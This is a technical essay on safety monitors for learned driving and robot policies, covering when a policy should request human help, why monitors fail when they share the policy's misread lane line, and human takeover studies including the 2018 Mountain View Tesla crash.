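Twenty people then supervised a real robot for three ten-minute sessions each while checking images as a second task. In one session, the robot never asked for help. In another, it asked when it had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. In the third, it used the learned policy.

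| | No requests | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Requests per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Requests followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned policy explored more ground with fewer requests, and participants reported less workload. This is better evidence about human effort than the counts of expert steps in AIM's tests, because the participants had other work to do and could ignore a request. Participants' trust in the robot did not differ significantly between the sessions. Most of them were novices, and the study did not compare the learned policy with ensemble variance.

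The robot could usually wait for help. With the learned policy, it took an average of 11 seconds from a request until it was exploring effectively again. A car drifting towards a kerb may have less than one second. If a system is trained on the outcomes of past requests, and the recorded requests near the edge all came too late for the person to help, it might learn that asking there is pointless, when it should have learned to ask earlier. To prevent this, the recordings would have to include requests made early enough for the person to help.

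## Judging where the action leads

AIM compares the policy's action with an expert's, so it can miss a slow drift towards a kerb, where the two actions differ only slightly. A monitor can instead predict where the action will take the car, and request help if the car would leave the road or hit something. This prediction does not depend on how closely the networks agree, so the monitor can catch a confident error, but it needs the location of the road edge.

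### Checking the projected path

Under the simplest rule, the system requests help when the time to line crossing falls below a limit. Suppose five networks agree on a steering command that will take the car over the road edge in half a second. The ensemble variance is too low to trigger a request, but half a second is below any reasonable limit. An engineer can base the limit on the time a person needs to respond, which makes it easier to justify than a variance threshold.

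The usual estimate of the time until the car reaches the road edge assumes that the car keeps its present course, so it can be too short or too long. With 0.5 metres left and a heading error of 1 degree at 25 metres per second, the estimate is 1.1 seconds. But if the policy is already steering back, accelerating the car towards the lane at 1 metre per second squared, the car moves out only another 0.1 metres and needs no help. The estimate is too long when the car has just begun to turn towards the edge. A better monitor predicts the path that the policy's own action would produce.

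*AURA* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) describes such a rule for a pavement delivery robot. The robot's policy plans a path a few seconds ahead. The rule projects this path onto the front camera image as a strip as wide as the robot, and a separate network marks impassable regions such as obstacles and walls. If more than 10 per cent of the strip overlaps those regions, the rule triggers a request for a takeover. A second check uses a large vision-language model to compare the planned path with a human operator's path and judge whether a person should take over. A robot driving alone could not use this second check in the same form, because it would have no human path for comparison.

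In the paper's diagram, the system holds back the proposed action until both checks have approved it. In the experiments, Ma and colleagues instead ran several policies on recorded video from 29 scenarios, gave the policies deliberately inaccurate target points, and let the checks stand in for a person who decides when to take over. They did not use the checks to label training data. In the tests with a real robot, on 16 routes totalling about 2.8 kilometres, people supervised and intervened.

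Assuming that each takeover lasts two seconds, a person would have controlled the robot for 22 per cent of the recorded video with AURA's policy, and for 42 and 54.5 per cent with two other policies. These figures rank the policies by how often the checks flagged their paths, but do not show how often the checks were right.

The 10 per cent rule would work poorly for a car near the road edge, because nearby ground fills most of a camera image. On flat ground, a metre of path at distance z covers an area proportional to 1/z³. Suppose the visible path runs from 5 to 50 metres ahead. About 90 per cent of the strip's area in the image then belongs to the first 10 metres. For a car 1.8 metres wide and heading 1 degree towards the edge, the overlap is:

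| Margin at the camera | Overlap in the image | Overlap on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 1.3% | 16% |
| 0 m | 8.8% | 27% |

At 25 metres per second, the car in the first row will cross the edge in under half a second, yet the rule does not trigger a takeover. Even when the car's side is already at the edge, the overlap in the image is less than 10 per cent. A slow robot has more time than a car to react to a wall that covers only a small part of its path. For a car, an engineer could measure the overlap on a plan of the ground instead of in the image, or have the car request help if any part of its path leaves the road within two seconds. The definition of "impassable" would also have to change, because a car can easily drive over a painted line or a soft verge.

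### Estimating whether the task will succeed

A learned risk estimate needs no explicit model of the car's motion. ThriftyDAgger, whose novelty gate uses ensemble variance, has a second gate of this kind. Hoque and colleagues train a network to estimate Q(s, a), the expected value of γᵏ, where k is the number of steps until the robot reaches its goal and γ is a number slightly below 1. If the robot never reaches the goal, the value is zero. The risk is then

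Risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a)

During training, the target for Q is 1 if the robot is in a goal state. Otherwise it is γ × Q(s′, a′), where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy would take there. The designer has to supply a function that recognises success, which is the only outside signal. Nobody labels failures, but a failed attempt never produces a target of 1, so the states along it keep low values unless successful attempts also pass through them.

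The system requests help if the novelty or risk of the policy's action exceeds its threshold, and the user's budget sets both thresholds. The robot's risk must also be below the median for the states it has visited before it regains control. This limit is much stricter than the threshold for requesting help, so that control doesn't keep switching back and forth.

Hoque and colleagues prefer an estimate of risk to a measure of disagreement with the expert because a large difference between the policy's action and the expert's may not matter while a robot arm moves through free space, but a small one can ruin a grasp. Likewise, a small difference matters more near a lane edge than on a wide, empty road. In the ring task, high-risk states included those where the ring was wedged against the side of the cylinder. Such states can be familiar to the policy and therefore low in novelty.

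But risk estimates alone were not enough. With a person available, a version with only the risk gate succeeded in 12 of 20 trials, compared with 18 of 20 for a version with only the novelty gate. The risk-only version requested help 0.33 times per successful attempt, compared with 1.35 for the complete method. These differences are uncertain with so few trials, but they are consistent with a warning from Hoque and colleagues that the learned risk can be trusted only near states the network has trained on. Their system relies on novelty in unfamiliar states.

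In driving, this estimate may barely distinguish safe states from dangerous ones if success means reaching the destination. With γ at 0.99 and ten steps per second, a car that is certain to arrive in one minute has a Q-value of 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.002. Its risk is therefore 0.998, almost the same as the risk of 1 for a car about to leave the road. ThriftyDAgger's attempts at the ring task last at most 175 steps, so the problem is smaller there. For lane keeping, an engineer could define success as staying on the road for the next five seconds.

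Judging where an action leads requires a record of whether the car stayed on the road. AIM lacks this signal, but a simulator can provide it for every drive, including those in which no expert intervened. On real roads, engineers can't let the car leave the road to collect examples, so they would have to rely on simulation, near misses or people's judgements about what would have happened.

### Comparing the action with a safe backup

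A high risk doesn't show whether a takeover would help. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, therefore compare the policy's action with that of a backup policy μ, such as one that brings a robot to a stop. Their network or motion model estimates Q(s, a), which here means the discounted probability of failure if the car takes action a once and the backup drives from then on. The backup takes over when

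Q(s, a) − Q(s, μ) > η

where Q(s, μ) is the failure probability if the backup acts immediately, and η is a threshold. The training signal is a cost of 1 when the robot enters a set of unsafe states that the designer has specified. For a car, this set could contain every position beyond the road edge.

An invented example with η at 0.1 shows how this differs from a threshold on risk alone:

| State | Risk of the policy's action | Risk of the backup | Difference | Takeover |
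|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the lane | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | No |
| Near the edge, steering outwards | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | Yes |
| Already sliding off the road | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 | No |

A rule that intervened whenever risk exceeded 0.5 would also intervene in the third state, where the backup can hardly do better. Wagener and colleagues see not taking over there as an advantage, because the policy can keep exploring during training. On a road, braking might still make the accident less serious, so a car would need another rule for such states.

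The comparison also tends to delay the takeover. A car drifting at 0.1 metres per second moves 1 centimetre in a step of a tenth of a second. If the backup can recover from both positions, the loss is close to zero and the drift continues. The rule intervenes only when one more step would make recovery noticeably less likely. This delay is acceptable if the backup is a program that reacts immediately. If the backup is a person who needs two seconds to react, the estimate has to count those two seconds, during which the policy keeps driving, as part of the backup, so the request comes earlier.

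Small losses can also add up. The theorem in the paper limits the failure probability with the rule in place to

estimated failure probability of the backup from the start + (σ + η)/(1 − γ)

Here σ allows for errors that make the estimates too optimistic. With γ at 0.99, an η of 0.01 adds 1 to the limit, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything. If η is zero but the estimates are wrong by up to 0.001, σ can be about 0.002, which adds 0.2. These are worst cases, and many errors would do less harm, but a learned risk estimate must be very accurate for the guarantee to be useful.

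Wagener and colleagues tested the method on a simulated point robot that had to stay inside a boundary while following a circle, and on a running robot that had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. During training, the policies broke these limits far less often than policies from standard safe reinforcement learning methods. To make the method more cautious, the researchers made the cost depend on the distance to the unsafe states, so it could rise before the robot entered them. That would suit a road edge, where departures should be rare.

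For the running robot, a simple rule predicted the robot's height after only the next action and intervened if that height fell outside a range slightly narrower than the permitted one. The rule prevented every violation during training, but the trained policy was consistently unsafe without it. Policies trained with a backup that planned several steps ahead were consistently safe. Wagener and colleagues suggest that the simple rule sometimes intervened in states where it would have blocked any action, so the policy could not learn to avoid the intervention.

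### Finding the last safe moment

*RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) searches directly for a safe manoeuvre. It defines the point of no return as the latest state from which such a manoeuvre still exists, and estimates this point by simulating several manoeuvres and checking where each one leads. The simulations run during training data collection in CARLA, where an expert program has access to the true positions of other vehicles and the shape of the lanes. The policy being trained, SimLingo, drives from a front camera.

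The search begins when the expert predicts a collision that calls for emergency braking:

1. A model of the car's motion simulates full braking along the planned path. If this avoids the collision, the policy keeps control.
2. Otherwise, the method tries paths shifted sideways in steps of 0.2 metres, up to 3 metres, and discards those that leave the permitted lane area. At junctions it also tries slowing to a half or a quarter of the current speed.
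3. If one of these manoeuvres is safe and the predicted collision is less than one second away, the expert takes over and carries it out. If the collision is between 1 and 1.5 seconds away, the search has to succeed in two of four consecutive frames.
4. If no manoeuvre is safe and the collision is less than one second away, the expert takes over and brakes.

A takeover that comes too early keeps the policy away from the difficult states it needs to learn about, while one that comes too late teaches it little about how to escape. About 38 per cent of the samples from these takeovers came from the fourth step, when the search had found no safe manoeuvre. The method therefore often intervened after its estimate of the point of no return.

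A preliminary experiment by Zhong and colleagues shows how quickly the chance to avoid a collision can shrink. They let the policy collide, then simulated what a widely used expert program would have done at each moment beforehand, which was mostly to brake on its planned path. In samples from the last second before the takeover, the program's plan still led to a predicted collision in 43 per cent of cases. Over the last two seconds, the figure was 30 per cent. If the two-second samples include those from the last second, the figure for the earlier second alone was at most about 11 per cent. Some plans failed because the program did not consider steering around the danger, so a predicted collision was not necessarily unavoidable.

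After training on the new data, SimLingo successfully completed 73.5 per cent of the short routes in one benchmark, up from 67.3 per cent. On routes about ten times as long, it covered 88 per cent of the distance, up from 70 per cent. In unfamiliar scenarios, its success rate rose from 55 to 66 per cent. Without the search-based trigger, the success rate on the short routes was 69.9 per cent, so the trigger's timing seems to account for part of the gain. Without the sideways manoeuvres, it was 68.9 per cent.

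None of this shows that the trigger would work well as a request for human help. It starts at most 1.5 seconds before a collision, which suits a program but would leave a person very little time. It also responds only to collisions with other road users. Lane departures make up 4.7 per cent of the training data and come from separate drives in which the expert took over after the car had left its lane.

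The road edge also has a point of no return, which is easier to calculate because the edge doesn't move. The car passes this point when its distance from the edge is less than the distance it would still move outwards while correcting. At 25 metres per second, with a gentle correction of 1 metre per second squared, that outward movement is about 0.1 metres for a heading error of 1 degree and 0.4 metres for 2 degrees. Zhong and colleagues warn that their estimate is not a physical limit, because other drivers may react and the search may overlook a safe manoeuvre. At a road edge, tyre grip would be a larger source of error.

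A car on a real road would have to predict these outcomes without the simulator's exact information. In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) replace the hand-written motion model with an ensemble of networks that predict the next state and the probability of a safety violation. They combine two quantities into a score they call fear:

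F = β × predicted probability of a violation + (1 − β) × predicted uncertainty

An expert takes over when F exceeds a threshold. The threshold falls when the networks' recent predictions of the next state were wrong, so the expert takes over more readily in situations that the system models badly. Unlike ensemble variance, this adjustment compares predictions with what actually happened. Hu and colleagues report fewer safety violations in simulated driving, on recorded traffic scenarios and with a real wheeled robot.

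### Giving the safe controller more weight

All the rules so far either leave the policy in control or replace it. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, mix the policy's action with that of a safe controller:

executed action = (1 − λ) × policy's action + λ × safe action

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1 and grows as the safety margin shrinks. In the paper, the margin can be any measure of how well an action satisfies a safety condition. For lane keeping, it could be the predicted distance to the edge minus a required minimum. If μ is the average margin under the policy's action, Δ the margin under the safe action, and σ how much the margin varies because the policy's actions are partly random, then

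λ = (βσ − μ) / (Δ − μ + βσ)

with any result outside the range from 0 to 1 moved to the nearer end. The constant β is larger if the designer accepts less risk. In an invented example, the policy steers 0.10 and the safe controller −0.30. Let β be 2, σ be 0.05 metres and Δ be 0.30 metres:

| Average margin μ under the policy's action | λ | Executed steering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 m | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0 m | 0.25 | 0.00 |
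| −0.10 m | 0.40 | −0.06 |
| −0.30 m | 0.57 | −0.13 |

A negative margin means the policy's action would bring the car closer to the edge than the required minimum. The correction doesn't depend on the policy being unsure, so λ is still 0.25 in the third row even if σ is zero. Mixing the actions also scales the policy's random exploration down to 1 − λ of its original size when there is least room for it.

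Cao and colleagues developed the method for training. When a conventional safety rule completely replaces the policy's action, the executed action no longer depends on the policy's, so the policy gets little information about how to improve. When the two actions are mixed, the policy usually still gets some. They report that, in simulated control tasks, the method was as safe as conventional rules and learned more smoothly. They also tested it on a real cart that balances a pole, but not on a car.

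The formula for λ assumes that the margin changes linearly as the action moves from the policy's action to the safe one. This assumption fails if the two actions pass an obstacle on opposite sides, but it is reasonable over short distances at an ordinary road edge. The method also assumes that the system observes its full state, including its true distance to the edge.

### When the monitor misreads the same line

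Suppose roadworks leave an old lane marking on a straight road, angled 1 degree towards the edge. The car's camera system identifies it as the true lane line, and the policy uses it to centre the car. At 25 metres per second, with 0.85 metres to the true edge, the car will leave its lane in 1.9 seconds.

A monitor that receives the same lane position gets a margin of 0.85 metres and a heading error of zero. The margin never shrinks, so the time to line crossing is infinite. A simulated look-ahead predicts that the car will stay in its lane, and Cao and colleagues' formula gives the safe controller no weight. These calculations are all correct for the line they use, but that line isn't the edge of the lane. If the safe backup also steers by this line, its action is as dangerous as the policy's, so the difference between their risks is zero.

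Learned risk estimates don't have to use the reported line. A network that estimates risk from the camera image might recognise an old marking if its training included drives in which such markings led to trouble. Without such drives, the image looks like normal driving in the middle of a lane, which nearly always succeeded, so the risk estimate is low for the same reason that the policy is confident.

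Missing information affects risk estimates just as it affects steering. If a soft verge is rare and looks like firm ground, even a well-trained network rates its risk as low, and the risk networks in an ensemble would all do the same.

Adding uncertainty to the risk estimate, as Hu and colleagues do, helps only if the uncertainty is high when the estimate is wrong. They calculate uncertainty by averaging the noise level that each network predicts, and describe the result as a sign of limited knowledge, but this average leaves out disagreement between the networks. If five networks each predict a noise level of 0.01 while their predictions of the car's next position differ by half a metre, the average is still 0.01. Their other safeguard, the error in predicting the next state, would also stay low at the old marking if the state includes only the distance to the false line, because the predicted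 and measured distances would both be 0.85 metres.

AURA's rule is partly protected because its segmentation network detects impassable regions, not lane lines. It might detect a barrier beside the road even when the lane detector follows the wrong marking. But both use the same camera image, so glare or snow can cause errors in both. And if the edge is only a painted line with a hard shoulder beyond it, there may be no impassable region to detect.

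The next table compares the signals for this car. In the last column, a second source supplies the true position of the edge.

| Signal | With the false line | With the true edge |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble variance | Low if every network follows the line | Unchanged unless the policy also receives the position |
| Time to line crossing | Infinite | 1.9 seconds and falling |
| Overlap of the projected path | Rises only if segmentation finds a barrier or other obstacle | Rises, but late if measured in the image |
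| Learned estimate of success | High if similar drives usually succeeded | Can fall if training included this position |
| Comparison with a backup | No difference if the backup follows the line | Rises as the backup's chance of recovery shrinks |
| Simulated look-ahead | Path stays in the lane | Predicts the departure |
| Margin-weighted control | Safe controller gets no weight | Weight grows as the margin shrinks |

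For this failure, a better source for the position of the edge would help more than a better formula. But the comparison does not represent all confident errors. If the camera system locates the edge correctly and the policy steers towards it anyway, perhaps because it copies its previous command, a simple time-to-line-crossing calculation already works well.

### Independent checks

A stored map of the road is one possible second source. The monitor compares the car's position in the lane according to the map with its position according to the camera. In the example, the difference between the two grows by 0.44 metres per second. Suppose the map position has a typical error of 0.1 metres and, to avoid false requests, the monitor requests help only when the difference reaches three times that. It then requests help after about 0.7 seconds, with 1.3 seconds left before the crossing. With a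 typical error of 0.3 metres, the threshold would be 0.9 metres, and the car would leave its lane before the monitor requested help.

Maps are least reliable where roads have changed. After roadworks, the new marking could be right and the map out of date. A difference between map and camera shows that one of them is wrong, but not which one. That can be reason enough to request help, since the person can look at the road, but it is a poor reason to let the map steer the car.

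Other sensors fail in different conditions. Radar can detect a metal barrier in fog but not a painted line. A laser scanner can measure the height of a kerb and may distinguish bright paint from a dark road repair, though an old marking can still be bright. Adding these sensors does not remove every shared cause of failure. Snow can cover both the kerb and the paint, and on a road with no kerb or barrier, radar and the laser scanner may have nothing to measure.

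A reconstruction monitor checks the camera image. Engineers train a network to compress and rebuild images from normal driving. It should rebuild familiar images well and unusual ones badly, so a large difference between the original and the rebuilt image triggers a warning. The monitor does not depend on the lane detector, so the detector's mistakes cannot affect it. But an old marking changes only a small part of an otherwise ordinary image. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the network is wrong by 0.5 on 1 per cent of the pixels, the average squared error rises by only 0.0025. A passing shadow could have a larger effect. The monitor is better suited to detecting a dirty lens or heavy rain.

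A second driving system can go further by planning its own path. If it uses other sensors and training data, it may continue straight when the first follows the old marking. Grewal and colleagues tested a similar design, in which separately trained networks detected most failures of deliberately faulty ones. However, those networks used the same kind of camera image, so they might all have followed the same false line. They would then have raised no warning, because the warning depended on their disagreeing with each other.

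Two sound systems can also choose different paths, such as when either side of an obstacle is safe. Requesting help after every difference would produce many false requests. A more useful test would have each system use its own measurements to check whether the other's path stays on the road. The old marking would then trigger a request, while a harmless difference in lane position would not.

A second system helps less the more often it fails in the same situations as the first. Suppose each system misses 1 in 1,000 dangerous situations. If their failures are independent, both miss 1 in a million. If the correlation between their failures is 0.1, both miss about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times as many. Worn markings, low sun and unusual junctions could cause such a correlation, even between systems with different sensors.

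To show with 95 per cent confidence that one system misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 situations, a car maker needs about 3,000 situations without a miss. It could test each system this way and multiply the two rates to get 1 in a million, but that assumes the systems fail independently. To measure the joint rate directly, it would have to run both systems on the same set of about 3 million situations without both missing the same one. Counting sensors or calling the systems separate cannot replace that measurement. A smaller test could still disprove independence. If both systems follow the same old marking in several of the first few hundred situations, the claim of 1 in a million is wrong.

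## What happens when the person gets no warning

If the policy, its uncertainty estimate and every separate monitor miss an error, only a person who is already watching can correct it. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "silent failure" for any automated vehicle failure that occurs without an explicit alert to the driver.

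A failure is silent if the person gets no warning, regardless of what the software computed. This can happen when the car's uncertainty estimate is high but its warning light is broken, or when the car computes no uncertainty estimate at all.

### Undetected errors, late warnings and wrong answers

The old lane marking described earlier can cause an undetected error, because every check that uses the false line passes.

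When a warning comes late, the system has detected the problem, but the driver has too little time to respond. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (Paula, Bauder and colleagues, 2023) describes road tests of Volkswagen's Travel Assist and Tesla's Autopilot, which both steer and control speed while the driver supervises. In tight bends, the cars could run wide into the oncoming lane, and the message telling the driver to take over appeared only after the car had crossed the centre line.

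The cause was a limit of 3 metres per second squared on the sideways acceleration that such a system may apply. At 25 metres per second, a car reaches this limit on a bend with a radius of about 208 metres, and on a tighter bend it runs wide. A system with the bend's radius from a map could calculate this and warn the driver in time. Late warnings of this kind are therefore much easier to fix than undetected errors.

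A person can also get a request for help in time and answer it wrongly. Suppose a car prompts a person to choose which of two lane lines to follow, and the person, who has just looked up from a phone, picks the old one. The car then leaves its lane despite the request. If the policy is learning from interventions, the wrong answer also enters the training data as the correct action.

A second test by Paula and colleagues suggests that people can easily respond wrongly. In a simulator, the car braked hard for no reason and without asking for help, and the driver had to press the accelerator to override it. Of 32 drivers, 25 did not, although half of the 32 had received the information about the system that a real owner's manual gives. The result shows that a driver can notice a fault without knowing what to do about it.

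### Experiments with steering failures

Mole and colleagues tested 20 people in a fixed-base simulator. Each supervised 192 short drives at 8 metres per second around a bend on a road 3 metres wide. At some point the steering developed a constant error. Without a correction, the car would have left the road 2.2 to 19.5 seconds later, depending on the size of the error. The drivers kept their hands loosely on the wheel and took over by pulling a paddle behind it. In half the drives, they also had to listen for target letters.

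The drivers reacted faster when less time was available. On average, without the listening task,

time left at takeover ≈ 0.33 s + 0.36 × time available when the failure began

With 2.2 seconds available, this gives a takeover after about 1.1 seconds, leaving 1.1 seconds. With 4.7 seconds available, the takeover comes after about 2.7 seconds, leaving 2 seconds. A reaction time measured in one kind of failure therefore cannot simply be applied to another. The listening task cut the time left by about a tenth of a second and made reactions more variable.

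The car left the road in only 9 trials, about 0.25 per cent of the total. In all 9, the driver took over between 0.25 and 0.9 seconds before the car reached the edge, too late to keep it on the road.

Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019), in *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers' responses and glance patterns*, tested 30 drivers at a motorway speed of 70 miles per hour in a simulator that moves with the simulated car. The automation switched itself off twelve times for each driver, and each time the steering wheel shifted by 0.2 degrees. A symbol on the dashboard changed, but there was no alert. In one drive, the participants only had to watch the road and read out words on roadside signs. In the other, they also searched for arrows on a touchscreen.

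The drivers took over after every failure, but in 50 of 356 cases the centre of the car had already left the lane. Of these, 35 happened in the drive with the touchscreen task and 15 in the drive without it. Drivers also took over significantly later with the task. The average times were 1.49 and 2.18 seconds. The paper's text gives the longer time for the drive without the task, apparently by mistake.

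Drivers took over sooner in bends (1.52 seconds on average) than on straights (2.41 seconds). But 32 of the 50 lane departures happened in bends, where the car needs more correction, so a fast reaction does not ensure a safe result. The drivers also improved with practice, which a driver whose car fails once a year does not get. Their average time fell from 2.21 seconds at the first failure to 1.57 at the third, which suggests that they had begun to expect failures.

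Drivers did worse in tests where the failure was more surprising. Paula and colleagues let their 32 drivers travel almost 9 kilometres without a fault before the car ran wide in a bend, on a road with oncoming traffic. None of the drivers controlled the situation safely. They took 1.18 to 1.74 seconds to react by steering, compared with the 0.6 to 1.2 seconds that the study gives for urgent, surprising events in manual driving, partly because they had to put their hands back on the wheel.

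DEKRA's *great need for research into human takeover from automated driving* describes a test in which the car drifted gradually into the oncoming lane while the participants were busy with another task. Most did not recognise the drift as dangerous. None took over both safely and in time, though six took over successfully but slightly late.

The most encouraging results come from real roads. In *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, Witt, Raisch and colleagues made a BMW drift towards the hard shoulder of a highway in Phoenix, Arizona. A safety driver in the passenger seat triggered one drift with a warning and one without. All 18 drivers with usable data steered back. They reacted after 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, significantly more slowly without a warning. Several crossed the line with one wheel, and the safety driver sometimes had to help steady the car after a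 driver overreacted.

The safety driver triggered a drift only when the driver was attentive and there was free space beside the car, so the study shows what people can do under good conditions. It may also understate the value of a warning, because every driver had already experienced one drift before the drift without a warning.

### Reaction times and the time left

The car in the earlier examples, with its 1-degree heading error, takes 1.9 seconds to cross the line from the middle of its lane. If the driver reacts after 1.49 seconds, the shorter of the averages from Louw and colleagues, the car's side is still 0.2 metres from the line. If the driver reacts after 2.18 seconds, it is 0.1 metres past the line. A car that starts with its side 0.2 metres from the line crosses in 0.46 seconds, so even the fastest driver in the BMW study would have begun to steer only just before the crossing.

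Mole and colleagues apply their results to two ordinary bends on which the car stops turning and drives straight on. One is a rural road with a radius of 500 metres, taken at 60 miles per hour, and the other is a motorway with a radius of 2,000 metres, taken at 70. They treat the car as a single point, so their times run until its centre crosses the line. The side of a car 1.8 metres wide gets there sooner:

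| | Rural bend | Motorway bend |
|---|---|---|
| Average takeover predicted by the formula | 0.7 s | 1.4 s |
| Side of the car crosses the line | 1.1 s | 1.9 s |
| Centre of the car crosses the line | 1.6 s | 2.7 s |
| Takeover if the driver needs one second more | 1.7 s | 2.4 s |

The extra second in the last row is an estimate, from a review of other experiments, of how much longer drivers take to respond when a takeover request surprises them. With this delay, the side of the car crosses the line on both bends before the average driver takes over. Mole and colleagues count a takeover as too late if less than half a second remains before the centre of the car crosses the line. By that measure, their model predicts that the extra second would make the car leave its lane in more than 75 per cent of such failures.

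For milder failures without the extra delay, the model predicts a departure in about 0.5 per cent of cases, or 1.5 per cent when the driver is also doing the listening task. Mole and colleagues consider their predictions a best case, because the drivers expected failures, had no traffic to deal with and mostly looked ahead. But the simulator did not move, which made failures harder to notice because the drivers could not feel the car begin to turn.

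### The crash at Mountain View

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X was travelling south on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, with Autopilot controlling its steering and speed. To its left was an exit lane. A paved triangle called a gore separated the two lanes, widening over about 190 metres until it reached a concrete barrier. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), the accident report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs the last seconds from data stored in the car:

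| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.9 s | Autopilot steers left towards the gore at 64 mph |
| 3.9 s | The car is about in the middle of the gore, no longer detects a vehicle ahead and begins to accelerate towards its set speed of 75 mph |
| 0 s | The car hits the damaged crash cushion in front of the barrier at 71 mph |

The driver died. The car never gave a visible, audible or tactile warning that it was driving through the gore area. The collision warning also did not sound, because its designers had not built it to detect crash cushions.

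The NTSB could not establish exactly why the car steered left. The line on the right edge of the gore was worn, and Tesla's engineers suspected the software had briefly lost its prediction of the lane or found a stronger line on the far side of the gore. According to GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash*, the NTSB said that the car detected a "right high-confidence lane line" about 3.5 seconds before the impact. By then the car was between the two lines that border the gore.

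That confidence may have been justified, since there was a painted line on the right. The mistake was treating the space between the two lines as a lane. A confidence score for each line does not show whether that space is a lane.

The car had given other warnings earlier, but none were related to the steering error. GlobalSpec's *Why did a Tesla veer left before a fatal crash?* reports two visual alerts and one audible alert during the last stretch on Autopilot, all because the system had not detected the driver's hands on the wheel.

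Insurance Journal's *Safety Probe Finds Tesla Driver Killed in Crash Reported Prior Autopilot Problems* (2020) reports that Autopilot had steered towards the crash area on previous trips and the driver had corrected it. On the day of the crash, he neither braked nor steered, most likely because of a game on his phone, according to the NTSB. If he had reacted within the 1.5 to 2.2 seconds typical of the motorway simulator, he would have had about four seconds left before hitting the barrier. Reacting then would probably not have kept the car in its lane, but it could well have prevented the collision.

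The outcome also depended on the crash cushion beyond the line. Another car had crushed it 11 days earlier, and nobody had replaced it. The NTSB concludes that the Tesla driver would most likely have survived if the cushion had been working.

### What crash records contain

The NTSB's published log gives the car's speed, steering angle, sideways acceleration, and distance from the vehicle ahead and from the crash cushion, but no estimate of the software's uncertainty about its path. The crash was a silent failure, but the log cannot show whether it was also a low-uncertainty failure. An estimate might have been low, or it might have been high with no rule connecting it to an alert. The reported line confidence makes a low estimate more plausible but does not prove it.

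In 2020, the NTSB found that most event data recorders did not store how a partial automation system had behaved and that no rule required them to. It called for a standard set of data that investigators could retrieve. In Europe, according to Paula and colleagues, a revision of UN Regulation 160 that took effect in October 2022 requires new cars to store the activity of assistance systems for up to five seconds before a collision. At Mountain View, the steering error began 5.9 seconds before the impact, so a five-second record would have begun after the car had started toward the gore.

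A useful record would include the uncertainty estimate, the threshold and the line the car was following, and it would go back further than existing records do. It would also have to cover lane departures that end without a collision, because when a person corrects a silent failure, there is usually no crash to investigate.

### Duties to warn

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which allow the driver to stop watching the road until the car issues a takeover demand. The system must detect every situation in which it has to return control, issue the demand, and stop the car if the driver does not respond. UN Regulation 171 covers assistance systems that require the driver to keep watching the road. Such a system must check that the driver is engaged, warn a driver who is not, and notify the driver when it detects that it has reached its limits.

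Software can only respond to what it detects, so a duty to recognise every such situation produces no warning when an error goes undetected. The duty has its effect earlier, when the manufacturer has to convince an approval authority that undetected errors are rare. Showing that any failure is rare takes a great deal of evidence.

Regulation 157 also forbids the car from crossing lane markings while it is keeping its lane, and an inspector can check this from outside, whatever the software detected. A car that crosses the line without warning has broken this rule even if it never had a reason to warn anyone. For undetected errors, rules about the result are therefore stronger than rules about warnings, though they do not help the person in the car at the time.

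Regulators can also restrict where drivers may use a system. Tesla told drivers not to use Autopilot's steering where lane markings were faded or ambiguous, but the car let them switch it on wherever it could detect markings. In 2017 the NTSB asked Tesla to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for, and in 2020 it judged the company's response unacceptable. Such a limit requires someone to identify difficult places in advance, such as a gore with worn lines where cars have repeatedly hit the barrier, but it does not require the car to detect its own error at the critical moment.

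In June 2018, Tesla extended what its software detects with an update that made the car tell the driver sooner to hold the wheel when it found an unusual lane line, or when it found no valid line and no vehicle ahead. This could turn some undetected errors into timely warnings. It would be less useful once the software had settled on a clear line in the wrong place.

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can only recommend changes. The regulator is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which the NTSB criticised in 2020 for waiting until problems occurred before acting. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million US cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks on driver attention, and NHTSA later began to examine whether the update was sufficient. The stricter checks made it harder for drivers to stop watching, but they cannot make the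 software detect that it is steering the wrong way. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation of about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that the company's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving, had run red lights and entered opposing lanes.

### Continuous monitoring as the fallback

The great advantage of continuous monitoring is that a person watching the road does not depend on the system to report its own errors. The BMW study and the driver's earlier corrections at Mountain View show that such monitoring can work. People also use information that the car may lack. Investigators who drove past the gore at Mountain View a few days later could see its lines despite some sun glare.

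Without a warning, a driver whose attention lapses at the wrong moment can miss the failure. In the drive with the touchscreen task, Louw and colleagues found that only 34 per cent of drivers' fixations in the ten seconds before a failure were on the road ahead, compared with about 75 per cent without the task. A system that works well most of the time may encourage such lapses. Paula and colleagues cite a long-term study in which drivers took their hands off the wheel more often as they became familiar with the automation.

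Drivers probably relax most on roads where the car has always driven well, so they are less independent of the policy than a second sensor would be. A low-uncertainty failure in a familiar state may happen on such a road, when the networks' outputs agree and the driver is looking elsewhere.

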